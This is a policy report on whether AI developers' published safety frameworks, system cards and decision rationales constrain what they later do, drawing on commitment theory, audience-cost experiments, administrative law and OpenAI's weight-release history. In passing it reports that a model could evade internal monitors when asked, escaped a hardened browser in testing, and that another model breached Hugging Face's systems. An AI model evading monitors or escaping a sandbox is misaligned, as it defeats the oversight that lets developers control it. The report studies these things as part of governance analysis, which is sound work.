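# Do published decision rationales constrain what AI developers later do?

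## What AI developers publish about their decisions, and what being bound would mean

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, publish reasons for training, releasing, withholding or safeguarding a model. This report calls these reasons decision rationales. They appear in standing policies on dangerous capabilities, technical reports released with new models, and announcements that summarise the findings. Lawmakers have begun to treat some of these documents as a way to hold the companies to account. But the company that writes a rationale usually also interprets it, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the text, so it is unclear how much publishing a reason changes what the company does next.

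### The documents

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on severe risks. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what the company will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability that calls for action. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk, such as filtering a model's answers or protecting its weights from theft. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief could use them to run a copy. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

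The most useful comparison is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve contain some safeguards for released models and a provision for updating the policy. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

Developers publish a system card with a particular model to report the tests they ran, the risks they found and their reasons for releasing it. The format grew out of the model card, which dates from 2018. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta later formalised the system card, arguing that risk arises from the whole product and not from the model alone. Companies use the two names loosely and share no common template. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of documentation from five developers, describes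 OpenAI's card for GPT-5 as having the most extensive safety evaluations, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack and dual-use risk. Developers can also amend a card after launch. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI (2026) lists amendments to its card on 22 September, to flag that some alignment evaluations had changed, and on 29 September.

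So far, only Anthropic publishes Risk Reports. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes one every three to six months, regardless of launches, covering all its publicly released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Staff experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve it and then pass it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in the company's governance. A system card deals mostly with a model's capabilities and behavior, but in a Risk Report Anthropic must also assess its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, write that no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed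 in this structured way.

Most people see only the release announcement, a web page that the developer posts at launch. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's announcement for Astra, makes seven points and then refers the reader to the full card. Some are unflattering. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade internal monitors when testers ask it to.

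### From one framework to twelve

METR proposed the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also dates from 2023. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, according to the version list in its *Frontier Safety*.

Four days later, around an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to produce such documents. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the full text, lists the signatories, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu. They agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its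 risks below those thresholds. Under this founding text of the practice, signatories could change their approaches, provided they did so publicly and gave reasons.

Four more companies joined later. The number with frameworks more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The twelve companies on METR's list are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. California and the European Union have since written frameworks into law. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five of the largest developers published or updated fuller versions as compliance deadlines approached in mid-2026.

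Developers keep revising these texts. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, the framework's highest level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that most of the framework dated from 2023.

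### Promises, determinations and reasons

Discussions of these documents tend to conflate statements that serve different purposes. One kind is a promise about future conduct, which a company can keep or break. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, for example, OpenAI says it does "not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

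A threshold determination is a finding that a model has, or has not, reached a given threshold. It can be wrong, late or based on thin evidence, but a developer cannot keep or break it as it could a promise. Two days before the launch, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold". A model meets that threshold if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI cited a perfect score on a public benchmark for developing exploits. Because the model might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI also cited results on twenty more recent vulnerabilities. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the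 underlying machine.

AI developers also publish reasons for decisions they have already taken. In its first *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged the risk low in each of the report's four categories and concluded that its development and release of models to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. This reasoning defends past conduct and does not commit Anthropic to anything about its next model. Readers cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes what moved the decision-makers or is a post-hoc rationale, composed afterwards to defend a choice they made on other grounds.

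The distinction matters because a promise in a framework usually takes effect only after the company makes a determination. For example, OpenAI's duty to protect a Critical model during development begins when OpenAI finds that the model is Critical. A company could avoid such a duty without changing the promise, by not making the finding. Williams and Freund report that one reason Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy was that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers expensive measures or even a halt.

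The company also controls the standard for meeting the duty. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

### What would count as constraint

A published document constrains a company when it leads the company to act more in line with what the document calls for than it otherwise would have. If a threshold leads a company to test less thoroughly so that it can avoid declaring the threshold crossed, the document has changed the company's behaviour without constraining it. Constraint can also be partial, as when a framework delays a launch by a month or narrows who gets access.

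Nobody can observe what a developer would have done had it not published a document. Checking whether its conduct matches the document is a poor substitute, because a company may promise only what it already intends. Anthropic comes close to saying this in its current policy, where it separates its recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, which "we expect to achieve regardless of what any other company does". One of these plans is to maintain or improve its existing protections against misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. When Anthropic made that promise, keeping it required nothing new. The promise could still bind later, if the protections became expensive or competitors dropped theirs, and only Anthropic's conduct under those conditions would be informative.

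Loose wording adds to the difficulty. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found commitments so vague that outsiders often cannot use them to predict a company's decision or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualify even major steps like a pause in development, which makes the commitments hard to break. Stelling and colleagues add that a company's documents may not reflect its practice.

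Even when a developer keeps a clear promise that is difficult to keep, something other than the promise may explain its conduct. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened safeguards, as its framework requires for a Critical model. But another unreleased OpenAI model had just breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI says that after the breach it paused certain training runs, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to harden its infrastructure, and held back some larger runs for longer. A company with no framework might well have done the same after such a breach. The incident explains the delay at least as well as the framework does, and OpenAI does not separate the two explanations.

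A change to a policy also doesn't show that the policy had no effect. Suppose a company promises an expensive protection, spends two years building towards it and then withdraws the promise. The protections it has built by then may exist only because of that promise. Anthropic attributes its own policy's past success partly to a similar effect, which it calls a "forcing function". It says a public goal gets work done that requires several teams and can run against commercial priorities. This is the company's own assessment and deserves some discount for that, but it does address the relevant question of what would not have happened without the policy.

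Changing the text may itself harm a developer's reputation. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new version with a record of the differences by the day it takes effect, so critics can see what was removed. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Williams and Freund later observed that some people had lost trust in its other commitments. They thought the promise had raised the reputational stakes of releasing a model without adequate safeguards, but also that Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused. Both can be true, because a promise can discourage an action without being enough to prevent it.

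Amending is often easy, though, and an amendment can add obligations as well as remove them. Of Anthropic's five versions in 2026, the April 29 version added an obligation by giving the Trust power to demand an external review of a Risk Report. The number of revisions is therefore weak evidence about constraint. It is much more informative to examine what each revision added or removed, and whether it came just as the old wording was about to restrict the developer.

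### Four outcomes

An outsider can usually establish how a company's later conduct relates to what it wrote. Four labels cover the possibilities. They apply to reasons as well as promises, because when a company withholds one model for a stated reason, outsiders can ask what it does when the same reason applies to the next model.

A company has **followed** a statement when it does what an ordinary reading of the unchanged text would lead people to expect. For example, when Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

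A statement is **reinterpreted** when the company keeps the words but reads them in a way that allows what it wants to do. Anthropic's October 2024 review of its first year under the policy describes a small example. The company had replaced the placeholder autonomy tests specified in the policy without amending the policy, though it acknowledged that the text could be read as requiring an amendment. Anthropic thought the new tests were better, and they may have been. Reinterpretation is the hardest outcome to detect from outside, because no document changes and the company can sincerely say that it complied.

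A statement is **openly revised** when the company changes the text in public and gives its reasons. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. After this lapse, it extended the interval to six months, explaining that the change would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing.

The remaining label, **disregarded**, applies when a company's conduct contradicts a text it has neither changed nor plausibly reinterpreted. Strictly applied, it covers Anthropic's three-day delay until the revision, so the label does not indicate how serious a breach is. In a more serious case, the signatories in Seoul promised frameworks by the French summit of February 2025. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed four of the original sixteen (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute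 and Zhipu AI) as having published none.

Under some commitments, a developer can depart from the practices it has described without breaking the commitment. Anthropic, for example, commits either to keep its practices in line with the safeguards it describes in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next Risk Report. If it drops a safeguard and reports doing so, it has abandoned the practice but followed the policy. Whether a developer did what it said therefore depends on which statement its action is compared with, so each case has to begin with the exact wording.

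## How a published reason can bind its author, and how it can fail to

A policy that its author can rewrite restrains the author only if there is some penalty for rewriting or ignoring it. Several fields have studied where such penalties come from and how large they are, though mostly for savers, presidents, judges and government agencies rather than companies. Their work suggests that public reasons do constrain the people who give them, but that an author with a plausible explanation can often avoid much of the constraint.

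### Commitment devices

A commitment device is an arrangement by which an actor penalizes or prevents its own later change of course. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the appeal of such devices in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). If a buyer can prove that he is unable to pay more than a certain price, the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale, so the buyer gains by having fewer options. Public statements can have the same effect. Schelling described governments that stir up opinion at home against any concession before they enter international talks, so that their negotiators cannot give way without political damage. He also described how such commitments fail. A negotiator who has to retreat needs an excuse, and the best one is a new reading of the original commitment that allows the retreat.

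The social theorist Jon Elster studied how people bind themselves against their own future weakness. His model in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) is Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them. For Elster, an act of binding has to set off some process in the outside world, so handing control to the crew qualifies but a firm resolution to resist the Sirens does not. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he became more doubtful about extending the idea to whole societies, which have no outside party to enforce the constraint. Companies fall somewhere between individuals and societies. A board or a court can hold executives to a policy, but executives who can get the policy amended keep some control over the constraint.

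*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009), a review of the economic research, sorts commitment devices by the consequences of failure. A hard commitment carries a substantial penalty or reward, usually in money. An example is a savings account on which the saver forfeits interest after missing a monthly instalment. Breaking a soft commitment causes little more than discomfort, as with a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Most devices fall between the two.

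The review illustrates a hard commitment with a runner, Rachel. Before a ten-mile training session, she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. Without the contract, she would run only if the benefit, as she judges it on the road, outweighed the effort; the contract effectively adds $1,000 to the benefit. If she values the benefit at $50 and the effort at $200, the contract changes her choice. If the effort feels more like $1,100, she walks anyway and loses the $1,000. Bryan and colleagues add that the tired Rachel may be the better judge, because by then she knows how much the run hurts. A company revising an old safety framework can likewise argue that it knows more now than when it made the promise.

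Some people seek out hard commitments. When a rural bank in the Philippines offered 700 people an account that locked up their savings until a date or balance they chose, 202 opened one, although it paid no extra interest. Soft commitments, such as New Year's resolutions, seem to be more common, but economists have little theory to explain why they would be more than cheap talk, meaning statements that people can make or abandon without penalty. In a study of 3,000 people who made resolutions in 2007, 52% were confident of success but only 12% succeeded.

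Safety frameworks are mostly soft commitments. A company that departs from one forfeits no deposit but risks lost trust and embarrassment, which Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has discussed as an incentive. The comparison with people who commit themselves to saving or running is loose, because Bryan and colleagues deliberately leave out commitments made to influence others, and companies publish frameworks partly to influence governments, customers and rivals. Research on international crises offers better evidence about the consequences of going back on one's word in front of an audience.

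### What leaders pay for backing down

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon introduced the idea of audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home when they make a public threat and then back down. He argued that if the damage would be great enough, foreign governments have more reason to believe the threat. The theory was hard to test on real crises because leaders who expect serious damage tend not to make the threat, so historians seldom see the damage occur. AI companies can likewise avoid making promises that would be embarrassing to break.

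*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) avoided this problem by using survey experiments. Participants read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to send troops if the attack continued, and then sent none. Since the United States stayed out in both versions, any difference in approval of the president came from the broken threat. Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, motives and power, the American interests at stake, and how far the president had escalated before retreating. The broken threat lowered approval across a wide range of these conditions, and lowered it more when the president had escalated further.

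*Backing Out or Backing In?* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015), which later built on the experiment, reports that the penalty was 16 percentage points. Of those who disapproved, 72% cited the president's inconsistency, or 61% after excluding people who thought the president incompetent for misreading the situation. Most worried about the country's reputation, and only a minority objected to the dishonesty itself.

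Levy and colleagues also tested the opposite kind of broken promise, in which a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then goes in. They told some participants that the president had changed course because of new information about American interests, and that military experts agreed. In the summer of 2014, they recruited 2,226 people online and randomly assigned each to one of six versions of the scenario.

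| What the president said | What the president did | Share approving |
|---|---|---|
| Will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Will send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Will send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Will send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Will stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |

The president lost 22 points for backing out of a threat, compared with staying out from the start, and 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, compared with threatening force and using it. The second case is closer to that of an AI company that releases a model after promising to hold it back.

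Citing new information removed almost all of the penalty. A president who cited it when breaking a promise to stay out did about as well as one who had threatened force and followed through. A president who cited it when dropping a threat did 14 points better than one who had never made the threat. Levy and colleagues were following up a 2012 study by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in which 33% of respondents approved of a president who stayed out throughout and 39% approved of one who made a threat and then withdrew it because of new information. That difference was not statistically significant, so the safer reading is that the explanation only cancelled the penalty. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf's *Is There a Trump Effect?* (2019) likewise found that a stated justification shrank the penalty when the president backing down was Donald Trump.

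These results are a problem for anyone who relies on embarrassment to hold AI companies to their word, because a company revising a safety framework will nearly always say it has learned something. But the participants in the 2014 experiment had no reason to doubt the new information, because the scenario presented both it and the experts' agreement as fact. Some employees, customers and regulators may know enough to dispute a company's account of what it has learned. How much a company suffers for revising a promise probably depends on whether informed outsiders accept its explanation.

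Levy and colleagues suggest that clear wording may be one reason why breaking the threat hurt the president more than breaking the promise. The president had said exactly what would trigger the threat, so people could easily see the inconsistency, but they may have taken the promise to stay out as applying only for now. Levy and colleagues left this explanation for later work to test. If it is right, the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in AI frameworks makes a commitment less damaging to break as well as harder to check.

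Even a large penalty for breaking a promise may not deter a leader if keeping the promise would be worse. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz measured the political penalty for backing down without comparing it with the penalty for going to war. Their two large survey experiments measured approval of the president at every possible outcome, including war. A threat loses credibility when carrying it out would hurt a leader more than retreating. For an AI company, the corresponding comparison is between the trust it would lose by breaking a promise and the revenue or market position it would lose by keeping it.

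The other side in a dispute can also make it easier for a leader to back down. The experiments in *Untying Hands* (2021) tested whether a foreign state could do this by making a counterthreat, offering reassurance, or framing the retreat in terms of shared norms. All three could reduce public disapproval of backing down. An AI company may likewise face less disapproval for backing down when competitors relax their own safety rules, or when a government tells it that speed is in the national interest. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on AI companies, so this remains a conjecture.

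### Why a reason reaches beyond one decision

Audience costs attach to threats and promises, but much of what AI developers publish gives reasons for a single decision. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) that reasons can also bind, because a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Someone who tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa should not be surprised when the friend asks him to support another charity that does the same.

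A man who gives to one charity and says why can still refuse a second charity that fits the same reason. The second charity may differ in some way, or he may have run out of money. But he now has to explain his refusal, which he would not have to do if he had given the first time without a reason. Schauer calls this a presumptive commitment and compares it to a promise, because other people reasonably rely on the reason. In court, a lawyer who can point to the words of an earlier opinion has an advantage over one who has to explain them away. Similarly, a developer that says it is withholding a model because the model can find software flaws better than most experts has taken on a presumptive commitment to withhold the next model that can do so, or to say what has changed.

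The US Supreme Court has sometimes honoured such commitments and sometimes not. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948) it refused to let courts enforce private agreements that barred the sale of homes to buyers of certain races. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when the state's courts enforce it. Followed consistently, that reason would have covered a great many wills, contracts and trespass cases, and in later decisions the Court was unwilling to apply it that broadly. In *New York v. United States* (1992), by contrast, the Court said that the federal government may not compel states to administer a federal regulatory programme. In 2009, Schauer saw no sign that the Court had backed away from that reason.

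Judges who want to stay free to decide later cases differently can give narrower reasons, or sometimes none. A court that explains itself fully gives better guidance but limits what it can decide in cases whose facts it cannot yet foresee. AI developers face the same trade-off. A company that says it withheld a model "out of caution" tells readers almost nothing about what it will do next and gives up almost no freedom. The more precise a reason is and the more cases it covers, the more easily outsiders can test the next decision against it.

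Schauer allows that published reasons may be insincere. He describes the view of the Legal Realists, a school of American legal thinkers, that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. On that view, an opinion justifies the result but is a poor record of how the judge reached it. The opinion still creates expectations about the next case. A company's post-hoc rationale can therefore bind it later, even if the rationale had no influence on the original decision, provided that somebody remembers the rationale and asks about it.

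### Judging an agency on the reasons it gave

Courts judge US government agencies on the reasons they gave when they acted. This rule takes its name from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1943. The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a utility company's managers benefit from shares they had bought while the company was reorganising, citing earlier court rulings about managers' duties. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the refusal. The commission's lawyers had also defended the refusal on other grounds, including the agency's own experience, but the Court would not consider those grounds because the commission had not relied on them when it acted.

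The commission then reconsidered, reached the same result and explained it properly. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the second order. The rule forced the agency to give reasons it was prepared to defend, but did not change the outcome.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the rule had more effect. In 1981 the federal road safety agency had withdrawn a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts. It said that manufacturers would mostly fit automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the safety gain was uncertain. The Court pointed out that this was no reason to give up on airbags, which the agency had not considered requiring on their own. Car makers objected to an airbag rule during the case, but the Court set their objections aside because the agency had not made them itself. The Court held that an agency must give a reasoned explanation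 for withdrawing a rule, just as it must for adopting one. In 1984 the government issued a new rule that phased in automatic protection unless enough states passed seat belt laws.

The Supreme Court applied the same principle in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended a programme that protected from deportation about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children, saying the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after a judge found that explanation inadequate, a new secretary defended the decision with additional policy arguments. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision for new reasons, but could not defend the old decision with reasons it had found later. Justice Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that the rule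 exists to stop lawyers from inventing arguments in court and should not stop the head of an agency from explaining the agency's policy.

He fairly questions what the rule achieves, since a determined agency can start again and write a better explanation. But starting again takes time, and the agency must address the objections it skipped. In terms of the four outcomes used for AI companies, the Chenery rule makes it harder for an agency to preserve a decision by supplying new reasons, and steers it towards open revision. The rule applies only to government agencies. AI companies can replace their reasons without a court's approval, so any legal check on them has to come from elsewhere, such as the recent statutes on AI frameworks.

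### Defensive reasoning and policies that stay on paper

Having to give reasons improves decisions only under fairly narrow conditions, according to *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the experiments by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. It helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate right to ask, and will judge how they decided rather than how things turned out. When people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to shift towards that view.

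The effect of expecting to justify a position depends heavily on whether a person has already taken it. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger, participants wrote down their thoughts on controversial political issues either before or after stating a position. When they expected to justify themselves to someone whose opinions they did not know, those who had not yet taken a position weighed more considerations on both sides, while those who had already taken one spent more of their effort defending it.

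A system card is exposed to this second effect. Its drafters finish it around the time of a launch, when colleagues have usually been preparing the release for months, and they know which conclusion the company is hoping for. Anthropic's Risk Reports do better on timing because they do not wait for a launch, but they too have to justify models already released, and their drafters presumably know the views of the chief executive who approves them. By Lerner and Tetlock's criteria, an external reviewer who joins before the decision and examines how the company reached it should improve the company's reasoning more than a public that reads the result afterwards. Most of the experiments Lerner and Tetlock reviewed tested individuals in laboratories, often students, so it is uncertain how strongly these effects operate inside a company.

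A published policy can also fail to bind its author because it has little to do with anyone's daily work. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described how this happens in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Organisations adopt formal structures, such as written procedures, planning offices and evaluation systems, partly because outsiders expect them to. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work, and following them strictly might even hinder it. So organisations separate the formal structures from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Staff do the work as they see fit, managers avoid close inspection, and everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. Schools, one of their main examples, control teachers' credentials and students' timetables in detail but monitor what happens in the classroom much less closely.

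Decoupling can happen without cynicism. The people who write a policy may believe in it, and the people who ignore it may be doing good work by other means. A framework, a responsible officer and a review committee can exist whether the policy is working or ceremonial, so on this theory a better test may be who inspects the practice and what happens when it departs from the policy. Researchers' counts of broken commitments in medicine and business give some evidence of how often policies are ceremonial.

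### An invented example

A small calculation shows how these forces combine. The company and all the figures are invented for illustration. The company has promised not to release models with a certain dangerous ability until its safeguards pass an independent test. It has such a model ready, and the safeguards need three more months. Each month of delay costs $20 million, so complying costs $60 million. It has three other options:

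- **Reinterpret.** The company releases the model now and states in the system card that a brief review by a contractor counts as the independent test. There is a 30% chance that critics notice and make an issue of it, which would cost $100 million in lost trust and business. The expected cost is 0.3 × 100, or $30 million.
- **Openly revise.** The company deletes the promise, explains why and releases the model. The cost is a certain $40 million in lost trust.
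- **Disregard.** The company releases the model with no test and says nothing. There is an 80% chance that outsiders find out, at a cost of $150 million. The expected cost is 0.8 × 150, or $120 million.

If the company cares only about these costs, it reinterprets its published reason. Each row of the table changes only one of the original figures. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Comply | Reinterpret | Revise | Disregard | Cheapest |
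|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 | 40 | 120 | Reinterpret |
| Delay falls from three months to one | 20 | 30 | 40 | 120 | Comply |
| Chance that critics notice the reinterpretation rises from 30% to 50% | 60 | 50 | 40 | 120 | Revise |
| Cost of revising falls from 40 to 20 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 120 | Revise |
| Cost of revising rises from 40 to 80 | 60 | 30 | 80 | 120 | Reinterpret |
| Chance that outsiders discover the disregard falls from 80% to 10% | 60 | 30 | 40 | 15 | Disregard |
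| Fixed penalty for early release rises from 0 to 50 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 170 | Comply |

In this example, reputation alone makes the company comply only if reinterpreting the promise and revising it would each cost more than $60 million, as they would with a 70% chance of detection and a revision cost of $80 million. Closer scrutiny of the company's wording isn't enough by itself, because once the chance of detection passes 40%, the company revises the promise instead of reinterpreting it. Making revision more embarrassing isn't enough either, because the company can still reinterpret.

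The fourth row has a lower cost of revising. This could happen if the public accepts that the company has new information, as the survey experiments suggest it would. The sixth row could describe a promise about internal security, which outsiders can rarely observe. In the last row, the promise becomes a hard commitment. The company owes the penalty for any release before the test, however it interprets or rewrites its policy, and any penalty above $30 million makes compliance the cheapest option.

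Now suppose the company's leaders consider the harm an early release might do to other people as well as the company's own losses, and would give up $35 million to avoid that harm. Without a promise, they would still release early, because a delay costs $60 million. With the promise, the cheapest way to release early costs $30 million plus $35 million, or $65 million, so they wait. Here, a soft commitment that would not have restrained an indifferent company changes the decision of one already partly inclined to comply.

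## OpenAI's reasons for withholding and releasing model weights, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, OpenAI has publicly explained why it does or does not release the weights of its language models. It first withheld GPT-2's weights and then released them, did not release those of GPT-3 or GPT-4, and in August 2025 released the weights of two new models, called gpt-oss. Because OpenAI was deciding each time whether to release weights, readers can check each decision against the reasons it gave for earlier ones.

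A developer that keeps the weights runs the model on its own servers. Customers use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which connects their own software to the model. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off a customer. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can run the model on their own hardware and retrain it, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't recall the copies, so it can't undo a mistaken release. Weights can also leak before their planned release. In 2022 Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service launched, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

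### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). The model could continue a text coherently for a page or more. OpenAI feared people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model's weights, training code and dataset, and published only a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment, said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to give the field time to talk about the consequences.

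In a May update, OpenAI introduced a plan to release larger versions step by step, which it called staged release. The February announcement had contained no such plan, and MIT Technology Review described the change as a revised stance. By November, OpenAI was referring to its "original staged release plan". The four versions differed in size, measured by their number of parameters, which is roughly the number of weights.

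| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with it |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the first, but many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Partners and others had researched misuse and benefits since February |
| November | 1.5 billion | Barely more convincing than the last, with no strong evidence of misuse so far |

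OpenAI also said what evidence it would collect. Four universities and institutes studied how easily people believed the model's text, how extremists might use it, how biased it was, and whether software could detect its output. OpenAI kept its six-month promise by publishing a follow-up in August. It wrote that it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the August version could change this. Few of the safety frameworks companies wrote later are as clear about what would change a decision.

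On 5 November (Synced, 2019), OpenAI released the full model and published its findings. The evidence was mixed. In a Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that they could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, although OpenAI had said in August that a detector in real use would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

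OpenAI released the model anyway, partly to help others work on detection. It did not explain how serious a partner's finding would have had to be to stop the release. Its comparison also made the last step look small, because credibility rose by only 0.19 points from the August version to the November version, but by 0.84 from the May version to the November version. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can make a large total change through a series of small ones. OpenAI also admitted that it could not know about every threat of misuse.

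Still, OpenAI acted on its February reasoning. It held back its best model for nine months and organised research into the harms it had named. It had no commercial product at the time, so a wish to protect sales can't explain the delay, although it may have welcomed the publicity. The case for withholding had weakened by November, because others had released larger language models since August.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

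In May 2019 OpenAI had hoped to use staged release and sharing with research partners for future models too. In June 2020 it instead offered GPT-3 only through an API, its first commercial product. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights:

1. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
2. The models were so large and expensive to run that few organisations could use the weights, while an API would open them to smaller businesses.
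3. An API would let OpenAI respond to misuse, whereas it could not adjust access to a published model that turned out to be harmful.

The first reason is commercial and the third is about safety. The second is a good reason to build an API but a poor one to withhold weights, since OpenAI could have offered the API and released the weights too. It could also have published the smaller GPT-3 models first, as it had with GPT-2, and it did not say why it chose not to.

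On the same page, OpenAI addressed its earlier concerns about the misuse of GPT-2. It said that misuse was hard to prevent once a model was public, whereas with an API it could approve customers and review each application before launch. That reason applied equally to GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published seven months earlier, though GPT-3 was much more capable, which may justify the difference. OpenAI still planned to move gradually, but by widening access to a model it controlled rather than by publishing larger and larger versions. In the terms used for the other cases, it openly revised its approach.

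In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive, though other customers could still use the API. Of OpenAI's three reasons for the API, the need for money most easily explains the deal.

With GPT-4, in March 2023, OpenAI also withheld technical details. It wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it would not disclose the model's size, hardware, training method or dataset construction, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the secrecy was primarily due to competition, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy its work quickly (Kahn, 2023). He said safety would become an important reason later, as models grew more capable.

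He repeated this at Stanford in April, when an interviewer asked whether safety or money had driven OpenAI to close its models. Sutskever answered that capabilities were "still not that high" and that the field was in a "competitive phase" (Stanford eCorner recording, *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, 2023). He expected safety to become the obvious reason one day, and gave the example of an AI that could set up and run a biological research laboratory by itself.

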